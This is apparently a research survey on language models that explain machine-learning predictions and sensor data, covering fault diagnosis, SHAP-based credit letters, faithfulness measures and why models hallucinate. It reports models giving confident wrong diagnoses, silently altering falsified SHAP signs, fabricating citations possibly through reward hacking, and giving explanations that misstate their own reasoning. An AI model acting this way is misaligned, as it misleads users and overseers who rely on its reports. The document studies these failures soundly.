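# Language models as explainers of machine-learning predictions and sensor data: evidence on usefulness and error

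## How a language model comes to explain a prediction or a sensor reading

Banks, hospitals and factories use statistical models that return a result without explaining it, such as the probability that a borrower will default, a forecast or an alarm. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to supply the reasons, but its methods mostly return more numbers. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been giving those numbers, and sometimes the raw sensor data, to large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude and asking for a paragraph that a non-specialist can read. A language model used this way is a narrator, meaning that it explains another system's output or sensor data in prose.

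*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that covers every step from sensor reading to explanation. In the laboratory's liquid-sodium test facility, one loop purifies the sodium by cooling it until impurities drop out. The researchers connected a diagnostic program called PRO-AID to this loop. PRO-AID uses equations for the plant's physics, each relating several sensors, and treats any mismatch between the two sides of an equation (a residual) as a symptom. Operators then added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple on a heat exchanger in the loop, so the sensor was wrong but the plant was healthy. About a minute later, five residuals had become significant, a combination that only a fault in that thermocouple produces.

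GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of the finding, including the faulty sensor, the five residuals and the sensors involved in each. When the researchers asked why the other faults were ruled out, it answered that each would have triggered a different set of residuals.

Honeywell has launched a commercial control-room assistant that applies language models to a plant's own data and warns operators of impending problems (Honeywell, 2026).

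### Where the language model sits

At Argonne, PRO-AID made the diagnosis and GPT-4 put it into words. Other systems divide these tasks differently, and the errors that can occur depend on that division.

The most limited job for a language model is to reword an explanation that another program has computed. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe a current example for credit applications. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) estimates the probability that an applicant is a bad risk, and applicants above a set threshold are rejected. A second program calculates how much each input, such as the length of the loan or the balance of the checking account, raised or lowered that probability. It ranks the inputs by the size of their effect and keeps the top three. These go into a prompt with a description of the dataset, a note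 on what the scores mean, the applicant's own values beside the averages among accepted applicants, the probability and the threshold, and instructions on content and style. The language model writes the explanatory letter from that prompt, without access to the random forest.

For one applicant with an estimated 70% risk, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the loan's length of 48 months counted most against the application, and that the average among approved applicants was around 18 months. That average came from the applicant profile, not the scores, and including it makes the letter read as if it gives a reason for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish narratives like this, which link inputs to the decision by cause and effect, from descriptions, which only restate the scores in sentences.

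Engineers build similar systems for machines and buildings. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes a program that explains the output of models that detect power-system faults and predict buildings' energy use. The program compiles a structured summary of the prediction, the important inputs, the direction in which each input pushed the prediction, and some measures of explanation quality, then uses it to build the language model's prompt.

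A language model can also be given a counterfactual explanation to reword, instead of a list of scores. A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the prediction. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) find one for images by blurring each labelled part of a picture in turn and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. The prompt then names the part that changed the answer when blurred.

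When a language model isn't given a ready-made explanation, it has to produce one from the data. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a program collects live readings from a test facility with three fluid loops and arranges them into a description of the facility's state. It then adds the operator's question, such as whether it is safe to increase reactor power, and sends both to ChatGPT. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi gave language models either raw sensor readings or descriptive statistics and asked them to detect and classify faults and justify their answers in words. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (2026) describes a car-testing system that uses Mistral Small 24B as its reference model. The system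 returns a fault class, a physical location and the signals that count as evidence, such as the pedal-position signal for a fault in the accelerator pedal.

Designers often send the model summaries because the length of its input is limited. The version of GPT-4 that Argonne used accepted 8,192 tokens, around 12 single-spaced pages, so a separate program chose what to include. Dave and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess individual sensors itself, using their statistics. For a thermocouple that nobody had tampered with, it wrote that the mean was rising and the readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct but did not follow from the sentences before it.

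Some systems divide the work between a statistical method and the language model. In FaultExplainer (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024), a statistical alarm picks out six suspicious variables in a simulated chemical plant, and the language model then proposes the cause.

The language model has the most power when it receives the diagnostic tools' output and makes the final diagnosis. First, a specialist model, meaning a conventional statistical or machine-learning model trained for one diagnostic task, gives its label. The language model then receives the sensor evidence, a fixed list of possible faults and an added sentence stating the specialist's label, and it picks a fault. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) studies a version in which the prompt presents the label as a prior, or starting guess, and includes a warning that it is not physical evidence. In an industrial plant,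 the same prompt might also include alarms, maintenance records, a passage from a manual and a technician's note.

The specialist and the language model can make mistakes on different cases, so the language model has to decide in each case whether to follow or overrule the specialist. Kim's design does not train it to do this. A language model that only rewords an alarm can explain it badly without changing the alarm itself, but one that makes the final diagnosis can replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

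### What the numbers mean

Most of the rewording systems work from feature attributions. A feature attribution is a number for each input (inputs are "features" in the trade) saying how much it moved a model's prediction up or down. The most widely used kind are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. SHAP values satisfy an identity:

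f(x) = base value + sum of contributions

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the case x. The base value is the model's average prediction when none of the inputs are known.

Take an invented forecast of a household's electricity use next week. The base value is 160 kWh. Last week's use contributes +30, a public holiday −10 and the season +5:

160 + 30 − 10 + 5 = 185 kWh

SHAP arrives at a number like +30 by starting with every input unknown, revealing the inputs one at a time, and recording how far the expected forecast moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. For example, if revealing last week's use before the holiday moves the forecast from 160 to 194, and revealing it after the holiday moves it from 154 to 180, the steps are +34 and +26. The season adds 5 whenever it is revealed, so it doesn't change these steps. Each step occurs in half of the six possible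 orders, and the SHAP value is the average over all orders, so it is +30. The holiday moves the forecast by −6 when it is revealed before last week's use and by −14 when it is revealed after, so its SHAP value is −10.

In general, with M inputs and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

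where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In this example, the expected forecast is 159 when the holiday and the season are known but last week's use is left out. The +30 therefore does not mean that the forecast would have been 155 without last week's figure. Finding the effect of a particular lower figure for last week requires running the model again.

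Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive split meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input whose effect on the model grows never gets a smaller contribution. The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that v can be chosen in different ways and that the choice matters. Lundberg and Lee define v by what the known inputs imply about the unknown ones, then often approximate it by treating the inputs as independent. In a real household the inputs are related, since winter weeks tend to follow other high-use weeks. One choice of v might give last week's use +30 and the season +5, while another gives +22 and +13. Both splits add up to the same prediction of 185, so a narrator could quote either one correctly.

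### Three ways for a sentence to be wrong

Suppose the narrator for the invented household writes, "The public holiday added 10 kWh to the forecast," when the holiday actually lowered it by 10 kWh. This is an error of text fidelity, the agreement between the prose and the numbers the narrator was given. Anyone with the table can catch it, and so can a short program if the sentence is simple enough.

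Now suppose the language model writes, "The forecast is high because the model expects a cold week," when temperature is not among the predictive model's inputs. The week may well turn out cold, and the sentence contradicts no number in the table, but it is not faithful, meaning it does not reflect how the predictive model reached its output. Checking faithfulness takes some access to the predictive model or at least to a list of its inputs. Even a language model that copies SHAP values perfectly can give an unfaithful explanation, because the values themselves can be misleading. SHAP is a post-hoc method, applied after training, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that explanations of this kind may not follow the true rationale of a prediction.

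Finally, "Last week's use was high because the family turned up the heating." The model did rely on last week's use, and the +30 is right. But say the real culprit was a freezer with a broken seal, running day and night. Then the sentence fails on diagnostic correctness, which is whether the cause named in the explanation is the real cause in the world. Neither the table nor the model can expose the mistake, because neither contains the freezer. Somebody has to go and look. (The Argonne operators had planted their fault, which is why everyone there could tell that GPT-4 had named the right sensor.)

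Van den Bulck and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the narrative and the SHAP results, as does *How good is my story?* (2024). This report calls that text fidelity. A high faithfulness score in that sense is no evidence that the SHAP values describe the model well, let alone that the model relies on a real cause.

When the language model reads the sensor data itself, it is also the predictive model. Faithfulness then means that the reasons it writes down are the ones that produced its label.

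Errors in real explanations tend to be less clear-cut. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecast for a house near Paris in a week of November 2009. The prediction was 175.44 kWh, from a base value of 177.37. The week of the year contributed +24.0, use six weeks earlier −13.5, last week's use −11.8, and six smaller contributions made up the rest. GPT-4o's explanation reports all of these figures correctly. But it says seasonal factors raised the forecast "slightly", though +24.0 was the largest of the nine contributions, and it attributes the downward push to "decreases in recent usage". Last week's use was 184.7 kWh, which is above the base value but down from 216.4 the week before, so the forecasting model may in effect have been responding to the drop. GPT-4o could not have established this from the raw inputs and SHAP values in its prompt,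 but it stated the explanation without qualification.

A confident wrong explanation is fluent and definite but fails on text fidelity, faithfulness or diagnostic correctness, and gives the reader no sign of the failure. Khan and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's o1-preview attributed each of six odd readings to a fault that had not occurred.

### Convincing the reader and helping the reader

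Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is right. Prompts often request it directly. Martens and colleagues, for example, prompted for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made its prediction. Researchers can assess plausibility by asking readers whether they find the explanation convincing. An explanation is useful if it measurably improves what readers decide, predict or detect. Showing this requires a task with a right answer and a comparison with readers who did the same task without the explanation.

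The house near Paris illustrates the difference between a clear explanation and a useful one. The prompt to GPT-4o said that a lay reader needed to understand how much confidence to place in the forecast, and the reply advised trusting it, with a margin of 25 kWh either way. The household used 208.20 kWh that week, about 33 more than the forecast. One miss proves little, since the forecasts were off by more than 20 kWh on average and some misses of 33 are to be expected. Still, a reader could find that explanation clear, sensible and well organised and be no better at spotting the weeks when the forecast fails. Lukassen and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a text from its effect on later decisions. Clarity probably matters for usefulness, since a text that nobody can follow is unlikely to help anyone, but measuring clarity does not measure usefulness.

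### From templates to prompts

Before language models, programs put data into words by using templates. A programmer writes sentences with gaps, such as "The forecast is __ kWh, mainly because of __", and rules choose a sentence and fill its gaps. The prose is stiff, and every figure comes from the program. According to *How good is my story?*, researchers who first worked on putting SHAP results into words also treated the task as data-to-text, a strict summary of the numbers, and showed that small language models such as T5 and BART could learn it from examples.

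*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialogue system that uses a language model to interpret users' questions about a predictive model, rather than to write the explanations. A user might ask how important body-mass index is to a diabetes model's predictions for people over thirty. The language model translates this into a small formal language, roughly "filter the data to age over 30, then get the importance of BMI". The best version uses a T5 model trained for this task. The system blocks any output that breaks the formal language's grammar, so a computer can always run the result. To train the translator for a new dataset, the system inserts the dataset's input names into ready-made pairs of questions and translations, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs.

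An ordinary program then does the computing. If the question requires feature attributions, the program runs SHAP and multiple versions of LIME. For each method, it makes small random changes to the inputs that the method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. It uses the method whose top inputs change the prediction most. The reply comes from a template rather than a language model. In the paper's example, it tells the user that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight inputs.

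Slack and colleagues chose this design to avoid invented information in settings such as medicine. It leaves very little room for errors of text fidelity, but the system can still mistranslate a question and correctly answer something the user did not ask. The drawbacks are that the replies are short and factual, and that the user has to know what to ask. The paper's future work includes letting language models write the replies, grounded in the computed results.

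XAIstories, the system of Martens and colleagues, had GPT-4 write a full narrative from SHAP values or a counterfactual. Explingo is another pipeline that turns SHAP values into prose. Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, used a very simple prompt. They gave a list of input names and SHAP values to Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a local machine, and asked it to explain them. Later prompts grew longer, and those of Van den Bulck and colleagues include applicant profiles and group averages.

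When the language model writes the reply, it can add claims that nobody computed. Zeng and Zhu illustrate their method with a Titanic passenger whose predicted chance of survival is high because she is a woman in first class, "which historically had a higher survival rate". The historical remark is true, but it is not in the SHAP values, and a reader cannot tell which part of the sentence came from the prediction model and which from the language model's general knowledge.

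## Arguments about what such an explanation can and cannot know

A language model that explains a prediction or sensor data usually works from a summary, such as a table of SHAP values or a page of sensor statistics. Some explanations are wrong because the summary omits information, a problem that affects any language model and that training cannot fix. Others seem to be wrong because of how developers train and grade language models.

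### Two faults, one summary

Let C be the true cause of the case at hand, Z the summary and E the narrator's text. The mutual information I(C;Z), measured in bits, is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about C. If the narrator learns about the case only through Z, then

I(C;E) ≤ I(C;Z)

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. It holds for any narrator, including one whose wording is partly random.

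Take an invented cooling-water loop in which low flow has two equally likely causes, a clogged strainer and a valve stuck half shut. The narrator receives the last hour's averages: flow is down 30%, pressure at the pump outlet is up, and the water is warmer than usual. Suppose both faults give exactly these figures. There is one bit of uncertainty about the cause before anyone reads the summary and one bit afterwards, so I(C;Z) = 0. If the narrator blames the strainer with probability p, its chance of being right is

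½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. A larger language model gets ½ too. Yet either story reads well. "Debris has built up in the strainer, restricting flow and raising pressure at the pump" agrees with every number in the summary, and so does "The valve has not opened fully, restricting flow and raising pressure at the pump."

Engineers who design fault detectors call this a problem of isolability. In the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017), each fault has a signature, a pattern of zeros and ones recording which residuals respond to it, and isolating a fault means matching the observed residuals to a signature. The Argonne diagnosis worked because only one fault could produce that set of five residuals. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes a case where two faults reach the residual only as a combined signal, so no linear filter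 can separate them. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that when a fault's effect on the measurements overlaps completely with other effects, no fixed linear residual can isolate it at that moment. These results cover linear methods and don't rule out nonlinear ones, whereas I(C;Z) = 0 rules out every method.

In the cooling loop, averaging the readings may be what hides the difference between a clogged strainer and a stuck valve. A strainer clogs over days, while a valve can stick in a second, so a week of minute-by-minute readings would probably separate them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to any model that sees a record only through a description in words, and argues that training cannot recover information lost in the description. The paper also raises the objection that the prompt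 could include the record itself. That objection holds for the loop, because sending the readings changes Z and raises the limit set by the inequality. But if the sensors respond identically to both faults, the readings won't help, and somebody has to open the strainer to check.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the upper limit as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the right answer Y that the input X can remove. This share is zero when the input is the loop's hourly averages.

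General knowledge helps a narrator get closer to the best accuracy the summary allows. Suppose the operator's list has four equally likely faults, and the physics of the loop rules out two of them given the summary. Applying knowledge of hydraulics would raise the narrator's chance of picking the right fault from a quarter to a half. The summary already contained the bit of information needed to halve the list, but using it required that knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, an early language model whose internal representations contain no more information than the original sentence but are much more useful to other programs. General knowledge might also let a narrator identify a reading that no real plant could produce and warn that the predictive model's input is probably out of distribution.

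Knowledge of base rates is more likely to mislead. If strainers clog nine times as often as valves stick, a narrator that always blames the strainer is right 90% of the time. But its text gives no information about the particular case, because it would be the same if the valve had stuck. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts background knowledge as part of the input, and says that new information has to come from observation, intervention or independent verification. It also cautions that the inequality shows very little about which of two methods under the same ceiling is better. So the inequality can't explain why a narrator goes wrong when the summary it was given identifies the fault.

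### Attributions describe the predictive model

A language model that rewords SHAP values is working from a summary of how the predictive model uses its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function of the predictive model, a baseline (usually typical inputs) and the case being explained. None of these three is the cause of the event, so the invented household's SHAP values are the same whether the heating or the broken freezer raised last week's use.

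Attributions can also mislead about the predictive model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. A method is complete if its values satisfy the SHAP identity. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. For reasonably flexible models, no one using these values alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling how the model responds to a change in one input near the case.

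A SHAP value does not determine how a forecast would respond to a small change in an input. Suppose a model predicts electricity use from outdoor temperature alone, and its average forecast is 160 kWh but today's is 185 kWh. Completeness requires the SHAP values to add up to the difference, so temperature, as the only input, gets +25. It gets +25 whether the forecast falls or rises with each extra degree around today's temperature. A language model that writes "a slightly warmer day would have lowered the forecast" is right in the first case and wrong in the second, although the SHAP table is identical. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input being explained. Their construction keeps the model unchanged near that input and changes it further away, which shifts the average prediction and therefore the attribution.

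Shapley values close to zero do not show that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that drew this conclusion about the effect of certain eligibility criteria on the survival measure.

The theorem is a worst-case result over a class of models. It does not apply to linear models, and explanation methods might work better on the networks people train in practice than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time across a range around its original value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to that input. On simple tabular data, gradients (the slope of the model at the case) and LIME (a simple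 model fitted nearby) could do better, but on images every method was close to random.

Methods that score differently on the same networks and cases must be giving different answers. In the temperature example, two methods disagree though neither is wrong. Where the forecast falls as temperature rises, the gradient is negative but the SHAP value is +25, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change from today's temperature, while the SHAP value describes a comparison with the average. Slack and colleagues' dialogue system runs several methods and picks one by testing it on the model, but a language model that receives a single table has no indication that another method would have supported the opposite explanation.

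Retraining a model can also reverse the ranking of its inputs by overall importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that, when this can happen, no ranking can be faithful (it matches the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it puts every pair of inputs in order). Suppose a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Trained with one random seed, it relies more on income, and with another it relies more on the ratio. Any ranking that puts the two inputs in the same order for both models is therefore wrong about one of them. Reporting a tie avoids this problem but gives up completeness. The proof, which the researchers checked by computer, assumes only that retraining can produce models with opposite rankings.

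Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature-importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. A language model explaining a single trained model would write "income was the most important factor" and be correct about that model, but a bank that retrained on the same data might have to give applicants a different answer.

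*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) adds a more general limit. An explanation of a model's whole behaviour must be wrong about some of the model's outputs if it is much simpler than the model. A letter about one loan applicant can still be both short and accurate about that applicant.

### Why the text sounds certain

Instead of blaming the strainer, a narrator could write, "The readings fit a clogged strainer or a stuck valve equally well, so check both." This keeps everything in the summary and is never wrong in this example. Language models often choose a definite answer anyway, and why they do so is a question about training.

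The best-known account starts from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, generalised the argument. During pretraining, a language model learns to produce text that resembles a very large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, where half the examples are real and half are random errors. Any language model can do the easier task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. They then prove, roughly, that

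error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging validity

minus two corrections. One is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model is calibrated, meaning in this case that it gives about the right total probability to the statements it accepts.

A model can learn to judge grammar because grammar has patterns, which birthdays lack. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document was accurate. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how often the next item will be new.

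A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a narrator for the cooling loop with a 50% chance of naming the right fault averages half a point by guessing and zero by abstaining. If wrong answers carried a one-point penalty, guessing would also average zero. With a three-point penalty, it would average −1.

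One test of how scoring rules treat abstention used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. Its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, which would lower its place on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted per error. Stating the penalty in the question made models abstain more, though not enough. With three or nine points deducted per error, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

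Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that false answers come from how the model works rather than from incentives. In their view, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) continues patterns of text and cannot detect internally that it lacks a fact. Because it must always produce something, they argue, only an external check can make it abstain reliably. As evidence, they report that a separate program, which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, prevented all false answers in their tests.

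That is good evidence that external checks work where such a store exists, but much weaker evidence that nothing else can. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that language models can abstain when uncertain, and the SimpleQA results show them abstaining more as the stakes rise. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to match their abstentions to a stated tolerance for risk. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the trained models' hallucination rate fell faster than that of frontier models as the tolerance tightened. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call such abstention one more learned pattern of text, and perhaps it is, but an operator still benefits from it.

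It is less certain whether rewards cause the false statements. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) preregistered its predictions and put 900 questions to twelve open-weight model versions, some with only pretraining and some with later training too. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with the later training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the versions with later training but not in the pretrained-only ones. However, the rise was not steepest where fabrication is most tempting, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. Simple compliance with a request for sources could explain the same figures, and Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

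*Epistemic Traps* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which the language model is an agent that misunderstands how its rewards work. If training rewarded truthful answers 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, an agent that understood its rewards would always tell the truth. In this theory, an agent that misunderstands them can still rationally give false answers, and only stops when training rewards falsehoods less than half the time and truths more than half. If that is right, rewarding truthful answers slightly more often than false ones would not be enough to stop the false answers.

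### When the facts are in the prompt

The argument about rare facts, such as a birthday that appeared once in the training data, gives little reason to expect errors when a narrator only copies numbers from its prompt. The narrator does not have to remember that the week of the year contributed +24.0, because that SHAP value is in the prompt.

Kalai and colleagues' general theorem does cover prompts, and they give another source of error, a model poorly suited to the task. In their 2025 paper, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which makes letters hard to count. Comparing nine signed contributions also takes more than copying from the prompt, as does judging whether +24.0 counts as "slightly", which GPT-4o got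 wrong for the house near Paris.

The cause of a fault is more like the birthday example, because the training data doesn't show which part failed in this plant this morning. If the summary doesn't settle the cause either, the language model has several plausible answers and no way to choose among them. The grading argument also applies fully here. The theory therefore predicts few errors in copied figures, more in comparisons and calculations, and the most in the named cause.

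Supplying documents has not removed the problem in other fields. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. A model explaining sensor data can presumably also report a fault that the data don't show.

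### The dispute over faithfulness

Researchers broadly agree on what faithfulness means but disagree about how anyone could check it. Most of the argument concerns language models that explain their own answers, as a model does when it makes a diagnosis from sensor data and explains it.

A common way to test an explanation is to remove the words or inputs it marks as important and check whether the model's answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that such tests rest on three assumptions, set out by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, that fail for language models. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. However, models with similar accuracy can give quite different explanations, and one model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The second is that similar inputs get similar answers only when the reasoning is similar, but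 deleting a comma can change an answer. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently, but a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

Some of these objections are weaker when a language model explains a random forest. A trained forest always returns the same output for the same input and has no general knowledge to draw on. But its inputs can still be correlated, so an investigator learns less from removing one than it might seem.

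Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose judging an explanation by what it lets an observer predict. A language model answers a question about, say, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, in their experiments another language model, then sees a second patient who differs in at most two recorded features and predicts what the first model will answer. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

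(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so it scores 33%. The second patients come from real datasets, which avoids the strange inputs that deleting words can create.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2's answer was to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation gave a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer was to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

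A good score may not show that an explanation reflects the model's own process. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that language models have access to that process at all. Mayne and colleagues tested whether self-explanations draw on such access by replacing them with explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, self-explanations scored 30.2% to 35.9% and the substitutes 28.0% to 33.2%. The consistent advantage is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the substitutes kept roughly nine-tenths of the score, so an outsider who has seen only the question and the answer could earn most of it. Mayne and colleagues also caution that the score, as an average, may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

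Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure of an explanation's quality is enough for every task. Herrewijnen and colleagues want more attention paid to whether people can act on an explanation, though they accept that acting on an unfaithful one is unsafe.

The prediction test would suit a narrator that explains a separate predictive model, since an investigator can run the model on as many nearby cases as needed. A perfect rewording of SHAP values could fail the test, because the two temperature models have the same table but respond to a warmer day in opposite ways. An explanation could also pass the test while leaving out a real cause, such as the broken freezer.

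## Checks and ratings of the explanation text

Checking text fidelity requires only the explanation and the numbers the narrator received. Some researchers check it with a program, while others ask people or an LLM judge, a language model that rates text in place of a person. Many of these studies also collect ratings of how clear or convincing an explanation is, and the highest-rated explanations are not always accurate.

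### Extracting rank, sign and value

*How good is my story?*, from December 2024, uses GPT-4o to turn explanation text back into data that a program can compare with a SHAP table. A narrator receives the four inputs with the largest SHAP values, along with each input's value and average, and writes a story of about ten sentences. GPT-4o reads the story without seeing the SHAP values and fills in three entries for each input. Rank is the input's place in the order of importance, counting from 0. Sign is +1 if the input raised the prediction according to the story, and −1 if it lowered it. Value is the figure the story gives for the input, or blank if it gives none. A program then compares the entries with the table and reports the share that match.

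One story explains why a model gave a football team a 55% chance of having the man of the match. In the SHAP table, the team's two goals contributed +0.134 and its eight attempts on goal −0.051. The story presents the goals as a main reason for the prediction and the low number of attempts as a drawback. From the story, GPT-4o extracted rank 0, sign +1 and value 2 for the goals, and rank 1, sign −1 and value 8 for the attempts, all of which matched the table.

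To test the extraction, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs in 60 tables before the narrator received them. The program flagged all 60 resulting stories. It also flagged 8 of 60 stories that the researchers had written by hand. Seven of these contained a real mistake or an ambiguous phrase, and one was a false alarm. But a shuffled table usually puts several errors into one story, and one mismatch was enough for a flag, so the shuffling test doesn't show how reliably the method finds a single wrong sign among four.

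GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2 all got at least 96% of signs and values right. They were less accurate on the order of importance, with Llama 3 getting 82% to 83% of ranks right and GPT-4o at least 90%. The human writers did better on ranks (94% to 97%) but worse on values (93% to 95%) than any of the four models. A prompt that told the model to make the order and direction of each effect clear produced rank scores of 82% to 93%, compared with 64% to 80% for a short prompt with the same data but little guidance. Some of that gap probably comes from stories that never made the order clear, which the program also counts as errors.

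The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and three other models explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. Certain input values led the models to make plausible but false statements. Because those values were more common in some social groups, the fidelity of the text differed between groups, although a more accurate model removed that difference. When the prompt disclosed an attribute such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or framed their cases more negatively, which can happen even when every number is correct.

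*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same three entries to send corrections back to the narrator.

### Tables that contradict common sense

*How good is my story?* tested four language models on falsified tables, in which the sign of every SHAP value was reversed and the order of importance inverted, so that scoring more goals might now count against a team. A model that simply copied the false table would match the original signs only about 4% of the time, through ordinary slips. Mistral Large 2 matched them 15% to 18% of the time, and the other three models 24% to 31%. The models had apparently changed many of the false signs back without mentioning it. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had previously failed, where the false sign implausibly suggested that more failures help.

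GPT-4o also did the extraction here, and it might have read a sensible sign into a vague sentence, so the narrators may not account for the whole effect. The effect is still worrying, because a real SHAP table can contain strange signs when the predictive model has learned something strange or the input is out of distribution. Readers would especially want to know about those signs, and a score averaged over ordinary tables gives little idea of how often a narrator reports them correctly.

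The researchers also tried to score the reasons in the stories, such as the claim that aggressive play hurts a team's chances. No table can confirm such a claim, so they used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a string of text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Under Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers edited 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently for stories from the reversed tables, and it fell for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2. This is probably because the narrators gave sensible-sounding reasons for the false signs.

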